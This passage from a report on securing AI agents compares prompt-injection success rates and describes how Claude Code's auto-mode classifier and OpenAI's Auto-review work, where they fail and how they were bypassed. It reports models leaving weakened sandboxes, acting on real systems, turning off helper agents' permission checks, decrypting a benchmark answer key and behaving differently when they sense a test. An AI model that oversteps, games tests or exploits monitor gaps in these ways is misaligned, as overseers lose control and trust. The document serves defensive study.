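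OpenAI does not report attack success rates from before and after the training, so its account shows more clearly that the loop finds attacks than that it stops them. The new model also learns mainly from attacks like the ones the attacker found, so a person with a different idea may still get through. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden text to steer the agent. The employee who told the support assistant to deal with new mail made this kind of request.

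### How often attacks still succeed

The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark that tests agents in 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that a single attack succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview. VentureBeat reported that persistent attackers beat Opus 4.6's defences more than half the time.

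Later tests used other designs. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a second Gray Swan test, which allows 15 attempts. Digital Applied (2026) took figures from Anthropic's system card on attacks against coding agents, in which an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average rates for OpenAI's models across OpenAI's own tests. The rates in the table are comparable only when the test and number of attempts are the same.

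| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent Red Teaming | 1 | about 18% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Agent Red Teaming | 1 | 0.1% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | 1 | about 0.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | 100, adaptive | 5–6% | Anthropic |
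| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's second test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's second test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Attacks on coding agents | 200 per scenario, adaptive | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Attacks on coding agents | 200 per scenario, adaptive | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | average over tests | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

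Uneven risk is one possible reason why the 5–6% for Opus 4.7 falls short of the 9.5% that the formula for independent attempts predicts, but rounding could explain the whole gap. A single-attempt rate of 0.057% rounds to 0.1%, and over 100 independent attempts it gives

1 − (1 − 0.00057)^100 ≈ 5.5%.

This does not show that the attempts were independent. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the formula predicts, while uneven risk makes the attacker do worse. The published figures are too coarse to separate these effects.

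The attack success rate over many attempts matters more for the support assistant, because anyone can email it as often as they like. Suppose an attacker sends 100 versions of the email in case A to each of 20 companies with similar assistants, and the chance that at least one version succeeds at a given company is 5.5%. The chance that at least one company leaks its customer list is then 1 − 0.945^20, or about 68%.

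A measured success rate of zero does not rule out successful attacks. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the true share of vulnerable situations could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers look for vulnerable situations and exploit them repeatedly, rather than picking situations at random.

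OpenAI distinguishes between direct attacks on GPT-5.6, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, and indirect attacks, in which the hostile text arrives in a tool result. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded in about 0.05% of its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% of its indirect ones. The indirect rates for the other two versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. The direct and indirect tests may differ in difficulty, so the gap does not measure the exact effect of moving an attack into a tool result. But case A involves indirect attacks, and a company that looked only at the direct rate would badly underestimate its risk.

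Newer models have continued the trend. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test that Anthropic reported, but it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

All of these numbers depend on how hard the attacker tries. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks, 14 of which use software to search for wording that works. They found that most tests of defences still use attacks written by hand, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. This criticism applies less to tests with adaptive attackers, such as those on Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.

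### Staying within what the user authorised

Resistance to injection does not help when nobody is attacking. In case B, the support assistant has to notice that "clear out the old tickets" may not authorise permanent deletion, and then either ask or choose a reversible step. Training can reward both responses, but the developer still has to test how the model behaves when it has the chance to overstep.

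Anthropic tests this by giving a model a task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where gaps in the isolation let testers see what the model does when nothing stops it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often three models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
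| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to mean much, but the drop from 39% is large. These rates apply when the sandbox has a gap the agent can use, so they do not predict how often an agent will leave a sound sandbox during ordinary work.

Mythos 5 is the clearest evidence that resistance and restraint are separate qualities. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, according to Anthropic's system card. But it also went outside the weakened sandbox in more than a third of scenarios. A company that chose it for its injection score would have learned almost nothing about how it would behave in case B.

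An AISI evaluation of Mythos 5 had similar results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that testers asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

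A model can also overstep because it is wrong about its environment. In the four earlier incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Restraint training is less useful when the model treats real systems as simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found no other case as serious. That suggests such incidents are rare, although Anthropic relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

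Some oversteps seem to come from persistence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around a safety check to finish a task, for instance by overstating what the user had authorised. In under 0.01% of cases, it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Such actions are rare, but they disable another layer of safety.

The low figure for Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret because the model often treats its situation as a test. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read the model's internal state on transcripts from a separate behavioural audit. In 43% of the transcripts, they found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness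 changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

If awareness of being tested makes Mythos 5.2 behave better, 3.1% is too low an estimate for real use. Opus 5.5 showed less of this awareness in the audit and had almost the same sandbox result, which is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison is loose because the audit and the sandbox test use different situations. A better check would be to run the same sandbox scenarios with this awareness suppressed and see whether the rate rises.

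### Do better models need fewer layers?

One argument for relying more on training is that models are improving quickly. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate of single attack attempts fell from about 18% for Opus 4.6 to 0.1% for Mythos Preview. The sandbox rate fell from 39% to 3.1% between models released in June and November 2026. The other layers also have drawbacks, since approval requests interrupt people and fixed limits block some useful work. If the model hardly ever errs, these drawbacks may come to outweigh the harm the layers prevent.

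Training can also help where a fixed limit cannot. The support assistant may need permission to delete tickets, and no simple rule separates the tickets the company wants gone from those it still needs. A model that asks before deleting can prevent the loss in case B without losing the ability to delete tickets. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that when limits on the environment are unavailable, the model layer "has to pick up the slack".

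But Anthropic also says that protection in the model layer will never be completely effective, because training influences an agent's behavior without limiting what it can do. More capable models also find workarounds that nobody thought to block. Besides escaping a sandbox, Claude models have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Without being prompted to, one identified the benchmark it was taking and used that knowledge to decrypt the answer key. Neither case involved an attacker, so measuring the attack success rate would not have revealed the problem.

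Training can make a failure less likely without limiting the damage it can do, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the support assistant can reach 100,000 customer records and has a 10% chance of leaking all of them in a year. The expected loss is 10,000 records. Better training that cuts the chance to 1% reduces the expected loss to 1,000, but a successful attack still exposes all 100,000. If the company instead keeps the original model and limits the lookup tool to 50 records a year without a manager's approval, the expected loss is 5 records and the worst possible loss is 50.

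A cap that tight would be impractical for a busy support desk, and a looser one would protect less. Even so, a cap can easily protect more than a tenfold improvement in the model would, and it works whether the cause is an injection, a mistake or a dishonest employee. Falling error rates are a good reason to stop requiring approval for minor, reversible steps, such as drafting a reply, but not to let the assistant export the whole customer list, because a single failure there can't be undone.

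## Automated checks on what the agent reads and does

Even a well-trained model will sometimes misjudge what it is allowed to do, so developers have other models check its work from inside the harness. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. It combines an action classifier with a probe that scans tool results for signs of prompt injection.

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before running most commands, which made long unattended tasks impractical. Auto mode replaces most of those requests with automated decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

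### The path of a single action

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and publish the new version. Auto mode sorts each tool call into one of three tiers, and only calls in the third tier reach the classifier. As Anthropic describes the process, it goes like this:

1. Tier 1 covers tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with actions that the user's own settings allow. These run at once. Auto mode suspends very broad settings, such as one that allows every Python command, because a Python script can do almost anything the user can.
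2. Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run at once, because programmers can review them later in their version control software.
3. Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The harness sends these calls to the classifier. Its first stage gives a one-word verdict without any reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
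4. If the first stage flags the call, a second stage receives the same text with a different final instruction, which asks the model to reason carefully before it decides. The second stage can overturn the first.
5. If the classifier allows the call, the harness runs it. The probe scans the result before the agent reads it. When the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning that tells the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for.
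6. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a denial in place of a result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block.
7. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide.

Using two stages saves time and money because most actions pass the first stage, and the harness runs the reasoning step only on the few that look dangerous.

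The probe warns the agent but does not remove the hostile text, so its value depends on how well the agent has been trained to respond to warnings. Anthropic's results do not include a separate detection rate for the probe, so it is hard to say how much the probe contributes.

When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent receives the denial and usually finds another way after one retry. If every false positive ended the session instead, even a low rate would cut many long tasks short. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one denial.

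The limits of three and 20 denials are meant to catch an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. They are weaker when no user is present. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run that reached a limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but Claude keeps working, so an agent running overnight can keep trying other routes.

Claude Code can also delegate part of a task to a helper agent. In the helper's conversation, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never asked for would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, checks each of the helper's actions, and reviews the helper's work at the end in case the helper was hijacked by something it read. If this final review finds a problem, it produces only a warning, and the main agent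 still receives the helper's report.

### How the classifier judges authority

The classifier's instructions are to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to judge the script's contents. It treats commands joined together as one action.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Anthropic based its examples on its own incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent that could not log in began searching the computer for other passwords. A third agent failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with the check turned off.

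Everything these agents did was related to their tasks, so the classifier needs a strict standard for consent. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In an example from Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, a command that overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

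Some rules apply even when the user explicitly asks for the action. One is built in and forbids sending secrets or private data to outside destinations, and companies can add their own. The built-in rule covers cases like Anthropic's phishing exercise because the classifier only has to determine whether the command sends out secrets.

A model still has to apply the rule, so enforcement remains probabilistic. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a separate list of forbidden commands, which ordinary software enforces before the classifier runs. The same advice applies to instructions in the conversation. If the user says "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to publish code, but the harness may later drop that message when it shortens a long conversation.

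By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the online copies of the project that were already set up when the session started, and it treats everything else as outside. A company has to list its other servers and storage, or the classifier will treat them as possible destinations for stolen data. Claude Code ignores any such list in the project's own settings files, because otherwise a stranger could share a project whose settings mark the stranger's server as trusted.

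### What the classifier does not read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls.

Anthropic leaves the agent's explanations out of the classifier's input so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. Before deleting a file, for example, an agent might write that the user implicitly approved the deletion earlier. This may not be a deliberate lie, but the classifier is supposed to check such claims.

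Hostile text usually arrives in tool results, so leaving them out of the classifier's input protects it from prompt injection. If the support company used the same kind of classifier, the hostile email in case A might still persuade the assistant to send out the customer list, but the classifier would not read the email. It would see the employee's instruction to deal with new mail and a call that sends the whole customer list to an outside address, and it could block the call because nothing in the instruction authorises it. An attacker would have to mislead the assistant into making a call that also looks reasonable to a model that has not read the attack.

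When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read and contains more of the agent's own framing. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

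Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the harness checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier is also told whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. It also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, so a team can write a rule once for both the agent and the classifier. But a project downloaded from a stranger can come with its own CLAUDE.md, so outside text can still reach the classifier.

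### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which it used to measure false positives. The second was 52 real overeager actions, from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False positive rate, 10,000 real calls | False negative rate, 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
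|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can remove blocks but not add them. As a result, the false positive rate falls and both false negative rates rise.

The 17% miss rate is the most important number and the least certain. It corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate may also be higher, because Anthropic could only include overeager actions that someone had noticed, and the classifier may miss the same actions that people miss.

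In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

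Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that 100,000 of an agent's actions reach the classifier. Of the 100 dangerous actions, the classifier lets through 17 (17%) and blocks 83. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400, so only about one block in six stops something dangerous. A user who reviews the blocked actions will mostly find false alarms, and may start approving blocked actions without much thought.

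With the first stage alone, only about seven dangerous actions would get through, but the classifier would block nearly 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage prevents about 8,100 of those blocks but lets through ten more dangerous actions. This seems a good trade if the typical dangerous action deletes a file that the user can restore, but a bad one if it deletes a company's only customer database. A company could reasonably use the first stage alone for its few tools whose actions can't be undone.

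Retries add to the risk. If an agent tried the same dangerous action three times and the classifier missed each attempt independently with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one got through would be

1 − 0.83^3 ≈ 43%.

The attempts would not be independent, because a classifier that recognises a danger once will probably recognise it again. The calculation still shows why auto mode needs a limit on denials as well as a low error rate.

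Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action.

### Blocked actions and hardening against attacks

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked during internal use. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had prepared deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. After each block, Claude found a safer way or asked the user.

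None of these cases involved an attacker. They show that the classifier can stop serious overeager actions in real work, but the company chose these three successes itself, so they do not help estimate how many such actions the classifier misses.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project and clearer rules on handling data. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

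On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Over both sets, the false negative rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure might overstate the improvement because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. But if the old version had missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 7.8% of them (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same general kind.

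According to Anthropic, Apollo's attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% does not replace the 17% for overeager actions. The pilot also does not show how well the classifier would work against someone who studied the new version to find what it still misses.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar system, but Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit certain folders and run commands without network access. When it needs to do something outside those limits, it asks for permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second Codex agent can answer these requests in place of the user. The reviewer judges only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, and the sandbox's limits stay the same.

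*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, it would have stopped to ask 720 times.

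OpenAI also compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of those requests. If all of them were harmless, the false positive rate was 0.9%. But users sometimes approve requests they should not, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

OpenAI measured safety mostly on synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. It reports recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer catches, which equals 100% minus the false negative rate.

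| Test | Recall | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The figure for prompt injection falls to 90.2% when it includes attacks that delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues explain that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. MonitoringBench uses an easier standard than the other tests because it counts a sequence of actions as caught if the reviewer would reject any one of them.

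OpenAI's 9.7% for overeager actions is better than Anthropic's 17%, but the figures do not show which system is safer because OpenAI's cases are synthetic and Anthropic's come from real sessions. Anthropic's own classifier did much better on synthetic leaks than on real overeager actions.

The systems also differ in what the checking model reads. OpenAI's reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only lookups, though it seldom does. It can therefore check whether a file belongs to the user, while Claude Code's classifier often has to guess. This access also exposes the reviewer to hostile documents that can mislead the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such a system to provide firm guarantees.

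After a denial, Codex has to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. It stops after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

Auto-review depends on the sandbox, so a badly drawn boundary weakens it. If the support company used such a system for its assistant and put the ticket database inside the sandbox, the reviewer would never see the deletion in case B. OpenAI also warns that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks innocent.

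### When the request is vague

Both companies designed their own tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It uses a benchmark called AmPermBench, which has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches of a code project. The user's aim is clear in each request, but many are vague about what the agent may act on. For example, a request might say "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people have jobs with similar names. An answer key lists the permitted targets for each request.

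The researchers ran the requests through Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated test environments and recorded 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model compared each action with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

| Actions | Out-of-scope actions | Allowed | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
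| Those the classifier judged | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits in the project folder | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows a gap in the tiers. When the usual command for deleting stored files was not available, the agent often edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect in the test. Auto mode treats edits inside the project as tier 2, so the classifier never checked these changes. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the check. Anthropic allows such edits because programmers can review them later, which makes sense for source code but not for a file that controls a live system.

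The classifier also seemed to respond more to the size of an action than to whether the user had authorised it. It rarely flagged a command that deleted one of someone else's branches, but was more likely to flag one that deleted several at once. In high-risk settings, it caught more out-of-scope actions, but its false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. Overall, auto mode increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

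Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic tested on overeager actions from ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

Ji and colleagues describe the answer key as a mechanical application of what the user said. But in the broadest requests, the user asks the agent to deal with "the stale jobs", without saying "my", and the key still permits it to act only on the user's own jobs. A classifier could not derive that rule from the request.

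For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen models. The agents' permission checks allowed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. None of the three agents' checks blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly different rate from authorised ones.

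However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to Alex, in the test environment and for one named project. They submitted the same recorded actions to each product's check again, with and without the added sentence:

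| Product | False negative rate, original request | False negative rate, limits stated | False positive rate, original request | False positive rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Most of the failures in AmPermBench therefore seem to come from missing information. Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which changing a classifier's strictness normally cannot do. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

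Vague requests do not fully excuse these failures. Under auto mode's own instructions, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised, so the classifier should have blocked many of these actions because the request was vague. But applying this rule strictly would also have blocked authorised actions whenever the agent had to work out the target itself. Asking the user is often the better response to a vague request, but auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for questions.

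Using a stronger model for the check did not solve the problem. With the original requests, misses rose slightly in Codex, from 77 to 82 of 84, and in Qwen Code, from 25 to 26 of 35. In Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any second-stage questions and the harness treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of authorised actions, the same change raised needless blocks from 23 to 134 of 224.

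Yang and colleagues also tested whether a check works better when it can read tool results. They gave nine models the same checking procedure. When the requests stated the limits, the models missed 9% of out-of-scope actions without tool results and 2% with them. The difference was largest for cancelled jobs, where the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%, because the command contained only a job number and the owner's name appeared in an earlier result. Tool results did not reduce the overall error rate with the original requests, which did not state the limits. Knowing who owns a job does not help a check that has no rule about other people's jobs.

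This makes Anthropic's decision to hide tool results seem to have a bigger downside than its own tests suggested, at least for tasks of this kind. The experiment did not include hostile text in the results, so it does not measure how much protection hiding them provides. As a compromise, the harness could look up a few facts, such as a job's owner and status, and pass them to the classifier without the surrounding text. Claude Code already does this for unsaved work.

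Codex's reviewer rates both how far the user authorised an action and how risky it is. Even when the limits were stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually on the grounds that they were small or reversible. Verdicts also vary between attempts. In three runs on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's check allowed 13, 10 and 16, so an agent that repeats a blocked action may have it allowed.

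The researchers wrote the added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits and get others wrong, but a company can write down its most important rules in advance. In case B, a standing rule that the assistant may archive old tickets but never delete them would give both the assistant and the check a clear limit to apply.

### What Anthropic promises

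In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode with a prompt injection attack whose steps each looked harmless. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told him the system was working as designed. In his paraphrase of the reply, auto mode is a convenience feature that relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

Anthropic also warns in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But it has made auto mode the default, partly because auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers in one study, and because no prompt injection succeeded in an evaluation the company commissioned. Many users will never read the documentation and will reasonably assume that the default is safe enough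 for their work.

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He responded by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Rehberger likewise recommends running coding agents in a sandbox with limits on where they can send data.

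## Sandboxes, permissions and network limits

Unlike auto mode's classifier, the sandbox and network limits that Rehberger recommends are deterministic controls, so they do not depend on a model's judgement.

### How a hard limit works

Suppose a coding agent is working in one project folder and tries to open a password file elsewhere on the computer. The harness runs each of the agent's commands inside the sandbox, and the operating system applies the sandbox's rules to that command and every program it starts. When the command tries to open the password file, the operating system checks the file's location against the rules and returns an error. The operating system has no information about why the agent tried to open the file, so the error is the same whether the agent was misled by a hostile email, made a mistake, or is obeying a dishonest user.

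Engineers choose such limits by the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. But people often don't know what a task requires. *Permission-Minimality Testing for Coding-Agent Rules* (2026) describes a tool called *Aletheia* that tests whether a permission is needed. The tool reads the permissions requested for a coding agent in a project's rules, then builds one sandbox that grants them all and another that leaves one out. The agent attempts the same task in both. If it still completes the task without the permission, the tool reports the rule as suspicious. The result holds only for the task tested, so a different task may still need that permission.

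### Limits for the support assistant

A file boundary sets which folders an agent's code can read or change. Anthropic warns that a shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow shortcuts before it checks a location. If network access is denied by default, the agent's code cannot connect to an outside computer until someone adds its address to an allowlist of approved destinations.

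The support assistant can use the customer database without access to the password if the harness stores the password outside the agent's environment and attaches it to each outgoing request. An attacker who takes over the assistant can then misuse the connection while the attack lasts, but cannot steal the password and use it later.

Short-lived tokens, which are temporary credentials with limited rights, reduce the damage when a credential leaks. Suppose the lookup tool returns at most ten customer records a minute. A thief could copy 300 records with a token that lasts 30 minutes, but all 100,000 in about a week with a permanent password. Microsoft prefers permissions that expire when the task is complete, and recommends a time limit where that is impractical. Neither limit does much against an attacker who still controls the agent, because the agent keeps receiving new tokens.

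Each agent also needs its own identity, an account it shares with no person or other agent. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the user's passwords stay in the computer's password store, and the agent's environment receives a token with fewer rights. An administrator can revoke that token without affecting the user's access. Anthropic has not decided whether an agent should always have its own identity or sometimes inherit the user's permissions.

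The table shows what several limits would do in the two running cases.

| Limit | Case A: a stranger asks for the customer list | Case B: "clear out the old tickets" |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool returns one customer at a time, only for open tickets | The assistant can leak a few records, not the whole list | No effect |
| Email goes only to addresses in the customer records | Stops the email, unless the attacker is also a customer | No effect |
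| Database password stays outside the environment | The attacker cannot use the password later | No effect |
| Assistant can read tickets but not change them | No effect | Stops the deletion, and also stops useful work on tickets |
| Assistant can archive tickets but not delete them | No effect | Staff can restore every ticket |
| Assistant has its own account | Staff can cut off the assistant without locking out the employee | The log shows that the assistant made the change |

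A sandbox around the assistant's code would stop neither case. The assistant leaks the list through its email tool and deletes the tickets through its database tool, and both tools run outside the sandbox with the company's permission. GitHub documents the same gap in the firewall for Copilot, its coding agent. The firewall covers programs the agent starts through its command tool, but not the connectors that link it to other services. A company that has sandboxed its agent must still limit each tool separately.

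### A refund cap in the payment system

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer with a $149 order who tells a support agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. The developer could add a standing instruction forbidding refunds above the order total, but a prompt injection can override it. Saboo and Dong want software outside the model to enforce the rule.

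The payment system is the best place for it, because it knows what the customer paid. It can accept a refund only if

refund ≤ amount paid − amount already refunded.

Refunds on the $149 order then can't exceed $149 in total, however many times the agent tries and whatever the customer claims. The agent can still give a full refund to someone who isn't owed one, so the cap on the day's total is still needed.

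The code that Saboo and Dong publish with their article shows that a deterministic control can be consistently wrong. To keep the demonstration simple, it searches the text of each database update for "149.00" and blocks the update if that text is missing. This stops the $10,000 refund in the demonstration, but it would also block a correct refund on a $60 order and allow any update that contained "149.00" anywhere. The check should compare the refund amount with the order total instead.

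They also give each agent a secret key to sign every change it makes to the database. If someone later alters a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit finds the change. But if the agent requests the $10,000 refund, the signature is valid, because it shows only who made the change and not whether the change was right.

### Anthropic's three designs

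Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of three products.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox on the user's machine | Virtual machine on the user's machine |
| What it protects | Anthropic's systems and other customers | Files outside the workspace, from changes; the network | Everything on the computer except folders the user shares |
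| Cost | Time to start a container; no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files | Very little delay, but the user must understand commands to judge requests for exceptions | Time to start a whole virtual machine |
| What it leaves exposed | The contents of one session | The workspace, and other files that Claude can read | Shared folders and any services the user connects |

A container gives a program its own view of files and networks, but an ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer it runs on, so a flaw in the kernel can let the program escape. The containers behind claude.ai use gVisor, which places a second kernel between the program and the computer's own kernel to handle the program's requests. A virtual machine has its own complete operating system, so a program that takes over that system still has to get past the hypervisor,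 the software that runs the virtual machine.

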